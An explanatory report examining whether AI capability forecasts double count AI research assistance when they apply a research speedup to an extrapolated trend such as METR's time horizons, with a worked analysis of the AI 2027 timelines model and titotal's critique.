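# Double counting of AI assistance when research speedups are added to extrapolated capability trends

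## What does adding a research speedup to a trend mean?

Many forecasts of advanced AI extend a past trend in AI capability and then speed it up, because AI will help with AI research. The objection is that researchers already had AI help while producing the past trend, so the added speedup counts some of that help twice.

Whether a forecast double counts AI assistance depends on what went into its trend and what the forecaster meant by the speedup.

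### Two capability trends

A capability trend is a line or curve fitted to the measured abilities of successive AI models. One widely used trend tracks the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The measurements come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the nonprofit updates as it evaluates new models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter because models are more reliable on shorter tasks.

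A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task. The AI itself usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The figure also doesn't cover every job that takes a person two hours. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human times started each task without prior context, as a new hire would.

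Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters describe the trend by its *doubling time*. Through most of 2025, the usual figure was seven months, from a fit to models released since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The long-run figure stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

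These numbers are less certain than they look. The old tasks and test software gave a doubling time of 165 days for the models since 2023, so the switch alone shortened it by about a fifth. METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, and has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, combining scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one scale. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, fits a straight line to the models that had the top score at release. On data from 1 September 2026, the line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A separate line for non-reasoning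 models rises by 6 points a year. Extended to 1 January 2027, the steeper line reaches about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 166 to 176.

A speedup steepens a linear trend much as it shortens the doubling time of an exponential one. Doubling the pace of progress would raise the ECI trend from 14 points a year to 28, and would shorten a four-month doubling time on a time-horizon trend to two months.

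### From a trend to a date

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster chooses the level of capability that counts as the milestone and calculates when the trend will reach it. One example is the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, set the requirement at an 80% time horizon of one year and put the current doubling time at four months.

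Suppose, purely for illustration, that the best current model has an 80% time horizon of eight hours, or one working day. A working year is about 2,000 hours, some 250 times as long, and eight doublings multiply a quantity by 256. At four months each, 8 doublings take 32 months. In general, with doubling time $D$, current horizon $H_0$ and milestone horizon $H_1$, the remaining time is

$$T = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H_1}{H_0}\right)$$

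Small changes to the inputs change the answer a lot. Kokotajlo had earlier required a horizon of three years, and lowering it to one year removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at this pace. He and a colleague, Eli Lifland, had also earlier estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months, at which the same eight doublings would take 44 months. Over one quarter, revisions like these helped move Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

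### What drives the trend

A trend line fitted to model scores by release date includes the effects of everything that made later models better. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) splits AI progress into hardware, meaning how much computing power (compute) a company uses, and software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn compute into capable models. *Effective compute* combines training compute and algorithms into one measure by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a company trains with four times the compute, using methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

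*METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post, puts historical growth at three- to fourfold a year for compute and about tenfold a year for effective compute. Dividing the growth in effective compute by the growth in compute gives a yearly gain from algorithms of roughly 2.5 to 3.3 times.

Algorithms improve because researchers work on them. AI companies have hired more researchers, who have also had steadily better AI tools for writing code, finding bugs and running experiments. AI assistance therefore contributes to the trend largely through better algorithms, but we can't tell from the trend alone how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from the growing staff.

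A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that this whole mixture will keep growing at a similar pace, which is a substantial assumption even without an added speedup. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast pace would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. No fade was visible by June 2026, when the leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored within a point of Epoch AI's line. The paper also suggested that AI tools might offset the fade by speeding up research. A forecaster can expect a large research speedup and still expect a slower overall trend if they also expect compute growth to slow.

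### Labour uplift and the progress multiplier

Forecasters use "speedup" for two quantities. *Labour uplift* is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of researchers or engineers. The *progress multiplier* is the factor by which AI help raises the overall pace of AI progress, and it is usually much smaller.

Research speeds up less than coding does because faster workers do not shorten every part of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task of a top company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. They guessed that it would speed up coding about 100 times and software research as a whole about 5 times. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. For example, if coding took four fifths of a project's time, even instant coding would make the project only five times faster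 if nothing else changed.

Compute for experiments is a second brake. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research labour and experiment compute as partners: researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and the compute is useless without ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

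$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

With compute fixed, doubling the labour raises the pace of software progress by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour. The exponents are rough, but under any formula of this form, the pace rises by a smaller factor than the labour does.

Software is also only part of AI progress. The rest comes from growth in training compute, and faster researchers do little to bring new data centres online sooner. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to reports from Anthropic staff about the company's Mythos model. In it, Greenblatt guessed that overall progress would double if researchers did everything about 5 times as fast ("serial labour acceleration"). Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's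 model to require about 8 times. Anthropic thought a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Greenblatt took that to mean something like 40 times and did not believe it. People who agree that the progress multiplier is smaller than the labour uplift can therefore disagree eightfold about how much uplift a given multiplier requires.

Labour uplift is also hard to measure in itself. As METR (2026) pointed out in May, the result depends on which tasks are timed. A comparison on the tasks people did before AI understates the gain in value, because it leaves out the benefit of shifting time toward work that AI has made faster. A comparison on the tasks people do now overstates it. For example, if an engineer has an AI build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand, that looks like a twentyfold uplift, but without AI the engineer would never have built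 the dashboard. An employee who reports being "four times as productive" could have either comparison in mind, and a forecaster who applies that number directly to a trend as a progress multiplier makes a large error even without double counting.

### Dividing the remaining time

In the disputed step, the forecaster takes the remaining time from the trend and divides it by a progress multiplier from another source. With a constant multiplier of 2, 32 months become 16. If the count starts at the beginning of 2027, the milestone moves from September 2029 to May 2028.

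Forecasters often let the multiplier rise as models improve. If it rose evenly from 1 to 3 over the eight doublings, the 32 months would shrink to about 17.6. This saves slightly less time than a constant multiplier of 2, because the early doublings, when the multiplier is low, take up more of the calendar time.

The choice of trend interacts with the choice of multiplier. Here is the same division applied to the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026:

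| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time for 8 doublings | Same, at a constant 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 52 months | 26 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 34 months | 17 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 23 months | 12 months |

The recent fit with no multiplier gives 23 months, close to the 26 months from the long-run fit with a doubling added. If better AI tools are part of why models improved faster after 2024, a forecaster who halves the recent fit's 23 months to about 12 counts some of that help twice. If the faster pace came entirely from reinforcement learning and bigger budgets, 12 months may be a fair estimate.

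Whether a research multiplier can be applied to a forecast depends on the multiplier's baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined theirs by asking how many weeks of software progress without any post-2024 AI would equal one week with it. They guessed that people working without AI help, and with no growth in compute, would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They had the multiplier rise from 5 to 25 along the way, which gave a median of about 0.3 years. Dividing the four years by the multiplier is sound even if those guesses are wrong, because both use research without AI as the baseline. The 32 months in the worked example, however, come from a trend that people produced with AI tools available, so a multiplier that compares research with AI to research without it can't be applied to them without an adjustment.

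The baseline for a speedup can be hard to identify in an actual forecast. *METR Time Horizons* extends the current pace through 2027 and arrives at time horizons of about six months in early 2028. It includes a guess that models of that kind would speed up a company's internal research by around 2x, which would bend the curve upward. The post doesn't specify whether the 2x is relative to researchers with no AI or to researchers with the tools of 2025. The forecaster can apply the full factor to the trend only if it is relative to researchers with the 2025 tools.

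Whether a trend already includes AI help now affects forecast arrival dates more than it did when everyone's multiplier was close to 1. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to conclude that AI help was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All of the forecasters now thought 2027 likely, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they called for an urgent pause or slowing of frontier development. In the worked example, a constant 1.7 multiplier cuts 32 months to about 19, but if the four-month doubling time already included all of that help, the correct figure would still be 32.

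## When is the same help counted twice?

Most real trends already include some AI help, but less than forecasters expect AI to give in the future. The right answer in the worked example is therefore between 19 and 32 months, and it can be calculated with a single division.

### The missing division

Write $m$ for the progress multiplier. It connects the pace that forecasters measure with the *underlying pace*, which is the pace there would have been without AI help:

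$$\text{observed pace} = \text{underlying pace} \times m$$

The *base period* is the stretch of past data to which a forecaster fits the trend. If the underlying pace stays constant from then on, only $m$ changes, so

$$\text{future pace} = \text{base-period pace} \times \frac{m_{\text{future}}}{m_{\text{base}}}$$

A forecaster who double counts leaves out the division by $m_{\text{base}}$. The result is too fast by exactly that factor.

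Suppose the measured doubling time is four months, and AI help made progress 1.25 times as fast during the base period. Without AI, each doubling would have taken five months. When $m$ reaches 2, the doubling time falls to 2.5 months, half of five, and a milestone 8 doublings away takes 20 months. A forecaster who forgets to divide $m$ by 1.25 halves the measured four months instead, gets a doubling time of two months, and expects the milestone after 16 months.

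Applying the same shortcut to the base period shows that the 16 must be wrong. AI help sped up research by a factor of 1.25 then, so the shortcut gives a doubling time of 3.2 months, but the measured doubling time was four months.

The table shows the error for three levels of past help, with the same four-month trend and a future multiplier of 2. The shortcut gives 16 months in every row.

| $m$ in the base period | Doubling time without AI | Doubling time at $m = 2$ | Time for 8 doublings | Months the shortcut misses |
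|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.2 months | 2.1 months | 16.8 months | 0.8 |
| 1.25 | 5 months | 2.5 months | 20 months | 4 |
| 1.7 | 6.8 months | 3.4 months | 27.2 months | 11.2 |

In the top row, the error is about three and a half weeks, which hardly matters in a forecast like this. In the middle row, the shortcut cuts the time by a fifth, about as much as METR's change of tasks and test software cut its doubling time. In the bottom row, most of the speedup has already happened, so going from 1.7 to 2 raises the pace by only 18%. Which row applies depends on the base period and on whose estimates of past help one accepts. The AI Futures Project's model used to treat the present pace as the pace humans would have managed alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group called that assumption "increasingly false" and said it made the predicted dates too early.

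The error in months also depends on how large a speedup the forecaster expects. With a future multiplier of 5, the correct answer in the bottom row becomes 10.9 months, while the shortcut gives 6.4. The shortcut is still 41% too short, but the error is only 4.5 months. Double counting therefore moves the date most in forecasts that expect a moderate speedup over a long period.

$m_{\text{base}}$ has to describe AI progress as a whole. If better algorithms supply half of all progress and AI help makes that half go 1.5 times as fast, $m$ is 1.25. It also has to cover the same period as the fitted line. Suppose help rose steadily from 1.0 to 1.5 during the base period while the underlying pace stayed constant, and a forecaster fitted a straight line to the slightly curved data and got a doubling time of four months. That slope reflects the average help, about 1.25, so the doubling time without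 AI help was about five months. Dividing the slope by the latest value, 1.5, would give six months and make the forecast too slow.

### When the help was growing

All of this takes the underlying pace to be constant. The objection gets stronger if it wasn't.

Suppose $m$ rose from 1.0 to 1.2 over two years while the trend stayed straight. The observed pace is the underlying pace times $m$, so growth in AI help must have offset a 17% drop in the underlying pace, to 1/1.2 of its starting value.

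A forecaster who extends this line is assuming more than that researchers will keep the tools they have. If help stayed at 1.2 while the underlying pace kept falling at the same rate, the line would bend downward. It stays straight only if help keeps growing by 20% every two years, reaching 1.44 two years from now and about 1.73 after four. That growth is already in the extended line, and a forecaster may add only the growth beyond it:

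$$\text{future pace} = \text{base-period pace} \times \frac{m_{\text{future}}}{m_{\text{on trend}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{on trend}}$ is the level help would reach by the future date if it kept growing at its base-period rate. If help wasn't growing during the base period, this formula is the same as the previous one.

Suppose $m$ doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 over the next two years, and the measured doubling time is again four months. Applying the full 2.4 gives a doubling time of about 1.7 months. Dividing 2.4 by today's level of help, 1.2, before applying it gives 2 months. Dividing it by 1.44 instead, which also corrects for the growth in past help, gives 2.4 months. A forecaster who corrects only for the level of past help can therefore still predict progress that is 20% too fast.

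This correction is less secure than the simple division because it assumes that the underlying pace, which nobody observes, will keep falling as it did before. The 17% comes entirely from assuming that the trend was straight, and with a few noisy data points, a straight line can be hard to distinguish from one that bends by a fifth over two years.

Some of the trends in use weren't straight. METR's doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 but 89 days for models since 2024, a pace almost 50% faster. If AI help grew by 20% over those years, the underlying pace must have risen too, so growth in help can't have offset a decline. A forecaster using such a trend still has to divide by the level of help, but the argument from growth doesn't apply unless help grew faster than the trend's pace did.

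### Why the underlying pace might fall

Economists have a general reason to expect a falling underlying pace, which is that ideas get harder to find. The standard way to write this down goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} S^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the level of technology, which for AI could be the efficiency of algorithms, and $S$ is the amount of research going on. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as $A$ rises. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much a field gains from adding researchers, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a growth rate proportional to $S^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If $S$ stays fixed and $\beta$ is above zero, this rate falls as $A$ rises.

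The simplest case has both exponents equal to 1. A team of fixed size then adds the same amount to $A$ every year. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. To keep the doublings a year apart, the team itself would have to double every year. More generally, when research inputs grow at a steady rate $g_S$, technology settles into steady growth at

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \, g_S$$

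*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses $r$ for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put $r$ above 1. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a lower estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI. The difference matters a great deal for whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, but steady progress needs growing inputs at either value.

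Computer chips are the best-documented case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a steady growth rate of around 35% a year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared this growth with the number of researchers working on it. By the time they wrote, a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, had fallen by about 6.8% a year. By their accounting, a team as large as the one in the early 1970s would by then have needed about 36 years to double the number of transistors.

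Suppose a forecaster in 2017 had extended Moore's law and then added a speedup because chip companies were hiring more researchers. That would have counted the hiring twice, because growth in the number of researchers was already sustaining the trend. Only hiring faster than the historical rate of roughly 7% more researchers a year could have pushed progress above the trend. The stronger form of the double-counting objection holds that growth in AI help sustains the capability trend in the same way, so only faster growth than before would justify adding a speedup.

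The chip figures can't simply be applied to AI, however. As Bloom and colleagues define it, research productivity falls automatically whenever research expands and growth doesn't. They find that it fell by a factor of 41 in the US economy between the 1930s and the 2000s, but a factor of 23 comes from increased research effort and less than a factor of 2 from slower growth. They also suggest that productivity in chip research may have fallen so fast because companies expanded the research so quickly and used up the easier ideas sooner. The rate at which the underlying pace falls therefore depends on how fast the field is moving, including any speedup from AI help.

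"The pace without AI help" can mean two things. If AI companies took the tools away from their researchers tomorrow, the researchers would start from today's algorithms, with many of the easier ideas already found. If the tools had never existed, the algorithms would be less advanced and more of the easy ideas would remain, so progress in percentage terms might be faster. When staff estimate how much AI speeds them up, they compare their current pace with what it would be if they lost the tools tomorrow, which is the comparison the formula needs.

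AI help is also only one of the growing inputs, and probably not the largest. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, which is about 2.6-fold over two years. If AI tools raised each researcher's output from 1.0 to 1.4 times the unaided level over the same two years, effective research labour would have grown 3.6-fold, and the tools would account for about a quarter of that growth in logarithmic terms. Compute grew as well. In that case, AI help would have helped keep the capability trend straight, but hiring and data centres would have contributed far more.

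### Automation inside steady growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, shows that automating research need never bend the trend line upward. In the paper's model, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done, and output depends mostly on the slowest ones. Every year, machines take over a constant share of the tasks that people still do, and the people move to the remaining tasks. If that share is a tenth, a research staff of constant size has 11% more people on each remaining task every year.

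With $\lambda$ equal to 1, the long-run growth rate in their model is

$$g_A = \frac{g_C + g_S}{\beta}$$

where $g_S$ is growth in the number of researchers and $g_C$ is the contribution of continuing automation. Growth is faster than it would be without automation, but it's steady. Someone plotting this economy's technology on a logarithmic scale would see a straight line, and could easily take it for a picture of research before automation. Adding "the effect of automating research" to the line would count $g_C$ twice.

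By contrast, if $\beta$ is above zero, a single burst of automation leaves technology at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached, but the growth rate gradually returns to where it was. This conflicts with the simple division, in which a constant multiplier of 2 doubles the pace permanently. In this report's terms, the multiplier stays at 2 while the underlying pace falls, because faster progress makes the remaining ideas harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues think that AI research returns to its steady rate quickly, with a half-life of months, because its inputs grow so fast. If so, the simple division is safest over short horizons, and a forecaster who holds the multiplier constant for years needs a separate reason to think the underlying pace will not fall.

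Automation may account for most of the apparently steady growth of the US economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) asked what would have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines and people kept improving at their historical rates. In their main estimate, 87% of the growth in private-business productivity up to 2023 disappears. This figure is uncertain, partly because it ranges from 57% to more than 100% depending on how easily one task is assumed to substitute for another. The history of which tasks became automated also comes from queries to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". Even if the low end is right, a forecaster who assumed that past growth included no automation, and then added the effect of automation, would be badly wrong.

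The same model also shows that extrapolating the existing trend captures only part of automation's future effect. When Jones and Tonetti run it forward, growth speeds up for at least 50 years, because automation produces ideas and the ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, and people are no longer essential for any task, incomes become infinite in the model by about 2060. In both scenarios, a forecaster may add only the acceleration to the trend. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise considers 150 years of stable US growth at roughly 2% compatible with a coming acceleration.

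These models all assume that extra researchers speed up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible once AI supplies huge numbers of researchers, because research can only be split into so many useful pieces at once. On that account, an explosion still looks probable but would come later. Anyone applying a multiplier to a trend may therefore set $m_{\text{future}}$ too high if they base it on the gains from a period when AI added the equivalent of a few extra colleagues.

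### If compute slows down

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on compute, the input that has grown fastest. They took as given that both time horizons and OpenAI's research compute grew at constant rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. They then assumed that time horizon depends on effective compute, and that experimental compute is the only input to the research that improves algorithms. These assumptions imply that time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

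The derivation requires a power law between effective compute and time horizon, in which each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where only the compute differs and the algorithms are the same. The power law fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the highest compute levels. Its exponent was about 0.45, so doubling a time horizon takes roughly 4.6 times the effective compute. They don't regard evidence from two model families as decisive.

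The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If extra compute also has diminishing returns, as the levelling off may indicate, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

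The projected dates already look too late, because they start from a trend with a seven-month doubling time and METR's later fits found a much faster pace for recent models. But the argument still bears on double counting. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research labour, human or AI, doesn't limit progress, so AI help plays no role in the past trend. A forecaster who accepts this doesn't need to subtract past help from the trend, but can't add much for future help either, because better AI researchers would still be waiting for compute. It would be inconsistent to use the compute bottleneck to show that past help was negligible and then ignore it when estimating future help.

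An appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* relaxes the assumption and lets human labour contribute. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the result barely changes. With the appendix's estimates for OpenAI, the formula comes to

$$\text{time-horizon growth} \propto 1.31 \, g_{\text{compute}} + 0.64 \, g_{\text{labour}}$$

where each $g$ is an exponential growth rate. The formula also gives a rough idea of how much AI help it would take just to keep the line straight. Suppose compute growth slows from fourfold a year to twofold. For time horizons to keep growing as before, effective research labour would have to grow more than sixfold a year instead of 1.6-fold. If hiring continued at its old rate, AI tools would have to make researchers about four times as productive *every year*, and the trend still wouldn't speed up.

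That number depends on rough estimates from a single company, and it would be lower if labour mattered more than the formula allows. Still, it shows how a forecaster could correctly predict a large research speedup but be wrong to add it to the trend. The speedup may only replace compute growth that was needed to stay on the extended trend line. Adding it would then make the forecast too early, as double counting does, although the help is new and so isn't strictly counted twice. Dividing by $m_{\text{base}}$ doesn't fix this.

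### When the speedup is new

A forecaster can still add a speedup that is new. If AI help was negligible throughout the base period, $m_{\text{base}}$ is 1 and the whole multiplier applies. If help was substantial but constant, say 1.25 throughout, the forecaster divides the multiplier by 1.25 and may apply the full result. AI help didn't grow in that case, so its growth can't have kept the trend line straight.

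The gain from AI help can also grow exponentially and still barely affect the trend. Suppose AI help speeds up progress by 1% at first, and that this gain doubles every year. After three years the gain is 8%, so $m$ has risen from 1.01 to 1.08, or about 7%. After another three years the gain is 64%, and $m$ is 1.64. Extending the trend as a straight line includes only another 7% rise, which would take $m$ to about 1.15. The forecaster may add the remaining factor of 1.42. Years of exponential growth in AI help therefore don't show that most of the speedup to come is "already in the trend".

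## Did the AI 2027 timelines model count AI help twice?

The AI 2027 timelines model did count AI help twice, but this moved the predicted date earlier by about a month at most. The model applied a speedup measured against research without AI to a trend that researchers had produced with AI. A coding error in the same speedup moved the date earlier by nine months, and because of that error, one past acceleration was also counted twice in nearly half of the simulation runs.

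AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model behind its dates, which uses two methods to forecast when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. The time-horizon method extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for such a coder. The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds guesses about how long it will take to overcome remaining obstacles such as large codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's median was August 2027 with the time-horizon method and December 2028 with benchmarks and gaps.

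### How the code speeds up the trend

Both methods begin with a base time, the time the milestone would take at the 2024 pace of progress. It is measured in "2024-months", or months of progress at that pace. For the time-horizon method, Lifland started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and required a horizon of 10 working years. That is about 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at a doubling time of 4.5 months. In some runs, each doubling takes less time than the last, which lowers the typical base time to about 60 months.

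The code then shortens the base time with "intermediate speedups", meaning the help AI gives to research before the superhuman coder arrives. The write-up contains almost no equations, but titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the rule from the code. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist, who published the critique in June 2025.) If $P$ is the base time and $p$ is the progress made so far, algorithmic progress runs at a speed of

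$$v = m_0 \left(\frac{m_{SC}}{m_0}\right)^{p/P}$$

and the overall pace is

$$\text{pace} = \frac{v + 1}{2}$$

The 1 stands for growth in compute, which AI researchers don't speed up. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms and compute each supplied half of AI progress in 2024, so the two get equal weight. The starting value $m_0$ is about 1.1. The value at the superhuman coder, $m_{SC}$, has a median of 8.5 for Lifland and 5.5 for Jurkovic.

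The simulation moves forward one day at a time. With Lifland's values and a base time of 60 months, $v$ starts at 1.1, so the pace is 1.05 and the first day yields 1.05 days of progress. (titotal's walk-through gives 1.1 days because it leaves out the averaging with compute.) That progress raises $v$ to about 1.1013, and the second day yields 1.0506 days. After three days, the total is about 3.15.

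These steps compound. The first year yields just over 14 months of progress and the second just over 21. The last 24 months of progress take a little over seven months, and by the end $v$ is 8.5 and the overall pace is 4.75. In total, the 60 months of progress take about 31 months. Starting from April 2025, they end in late 2027, within a few months of Lifland's published median.

### The starting value

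Whether the simulation should start at 1.1 depends on how much AI help the base time already includes. Lifland and Jurkovic chose the 4.5-month doubling time by weighing three trends: 7 months for METR's tasks from 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months for the same tasks from 2024 onward, and 2.5 months for a coding benchmark since late 2023. AI researchers had chatbots and coding assistants for much of that time, so those trends already reflect whatever help the tools gave them.

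The 1.1 has a different baseline. It is the middle of Jurkovic's guess that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster than it would have been without them. The code therefore takes a pace that already includes AI help and multiplies it by a factor that compares progress with and without that help. This is the missing division described in the previous section. On its first day, the simulated trend runs 5% faster than the measured one, although nothing has changed.

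The forecasters have conceded that the model counted AI help twice. In an appendix to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives the group's views as of early December 2025, they wrote that using a multiplier of 1.1 on top of 2024-months "didn't make sense". They estimate that AI help was already multiplying algorithmic progress by 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024.

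The value at the other end, 8.5, doesn't need the same correction. Lifland and Jurkovic based it on the *Takeoff Forecast*, whose baseline is research without *post-2024* AI. That baseline is close to the 2024 pace used for the base time.

If the simulation starts at 1 instead of 1.1 and still ends at 8.5, the 60 months shrink to 32.6 instead of 31.4. This 1.2-month difference is about as large as the error can get, because it assumes the measured trend contained the full 1.1. With the group's estimates for 2024, the error is about three weeks.

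The benchmarks-and-gaps method mostly avoids this mistake. Jurkovic guessed that algorithmic progress would be 5–60% faster when AI saturated RE-Bench than in 2024, and Lifland roughly agreed. That is the right comparison, because the base time is supposed to be measured in months at the 2024 pace. However, more than half of the base time comes from direct guesses about how long each obstacle will take. For example, Lifland allowed six months for AI to learn to work without tests and detailed instructions. A forecaster who pictures researchers solving that problem with the tools of 2026 has already included some AI help, and we can't tell from the numbers whether anyone did this.

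### The rise to the superhuman coder

The starting value matters so little because nearly all of the speedup comes later. If $v$ stayed at 1.1, the 60 months would take 57. The rise from 1.1 to 8.5 removes another 26 months.

Running the code also shows a large effect. One forecaster guessed that removing the intermediate speedups from the benchmarks-and-gaps method would move Lifland's median from about the start of 2029 to about the start of 2031. The forecaster then ran the code and got March 2031. titotal reports a larger difference of four years for the same method.

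How much of this is double counted depends on how much *growth* in AI help the trend already contains. The AI Futures Project asked six people to estimate how much each past model had sped up algorithmic progress. Their combined estimate was a factor of 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the group used 1.0008 for GPT-3, which came out nearly five years earlier. Since algorithms count for half of overall progress, AI help would have raised the overall pace by about 4.5% between the two models. Extending the trend for another five years assumes a roughly similar increase, while Lifland's speedup reaches an overall pace multiplier of 4.75. If these estimates are roughly right, almost none of the forecast speedup is double counted.

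But the published code implied a very different history.

### titotal's backcast

A backcast runs a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. The rule for $v$ has no special starting date, so titotal ran it with negative time steps, using Jurkovic's median values. This gave a pace of around 0.6 in 2022.

A pace below 1 makes no sense if 1 means research without AI. titotal compared the 2022 value of 0.6 with a current value of about 1.1 and concluded that progress was now 66% faster. Those rounded figures give 83%. But the graph shows the overall pace, whose current value is 1.05, so the increase is 75%. If the unrounded 2022 value were 0.63, the increase would be 67%, so titotal's figure may well come from the unrounded curve.

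The mismatch with Jurkovic's guess of 3–30% is larger than any of these percentages suggest, because the guess was about algorithmic progress alone. The overall pace is the average of the pace of algorithmic progress and 1, so an overall pace of 0.6 means that algorithmic progress ran at 0.2. The code therefore implies that algorithmic progress became about five times as fast between 2022 and 2025 (or about four times, with the unrounded figure). Further back, $v$ approaches zero, which would mean that people made almost no algorithmic progress before AI could help.

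titotal also worked out what would happen if the same rule had to pass through sensible values for the past. With a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, $m_{SC}$ would have to be only 1.17, "barely any speedups at all". The reason is that the rule makes $v$ grow by a constant percentage. If it takes three years to grow by 10%, then after five years it has grown by about 17%.

This is a good argument against the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that 8.5 is too high. If the multiplier grew by a constant percentage, going from 1.0 to 1.1 would take as long as going from 5.0 to 5.5. There's no reason to expect that, because the first step means that AI has started to be useful, while the second means that AI which already does most of the work has become slightly better.

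Lifland's first reply, in June 2025, left this part of the critique mostly unanswered. The full response traced the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to let the *gain* from AI help, $m - 1$, grow by a constant percentage:

$$v = 1 + (m_0 - 1)\left(\frac{m_{SC} - 1}{m_0 - 1}\right)^{p/P}$$

The intended version assumes that going from an X% speedup to a 2X% speedup is about equally hard for every X. The code's parameters support this account, because they store each multiplier with 1 already subtracted, which would be an odd choice for the published rule. The two versions start and end at the same values, but halfway through, $v$ is 3.06 in the published code and 1.87 in the intended version. In the worked example, the 60 months take about 39 months in the intended version instead of 31. In the full time-horizon model, the AI Futures Project found that fixing the bug delayed the median by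 nine months.

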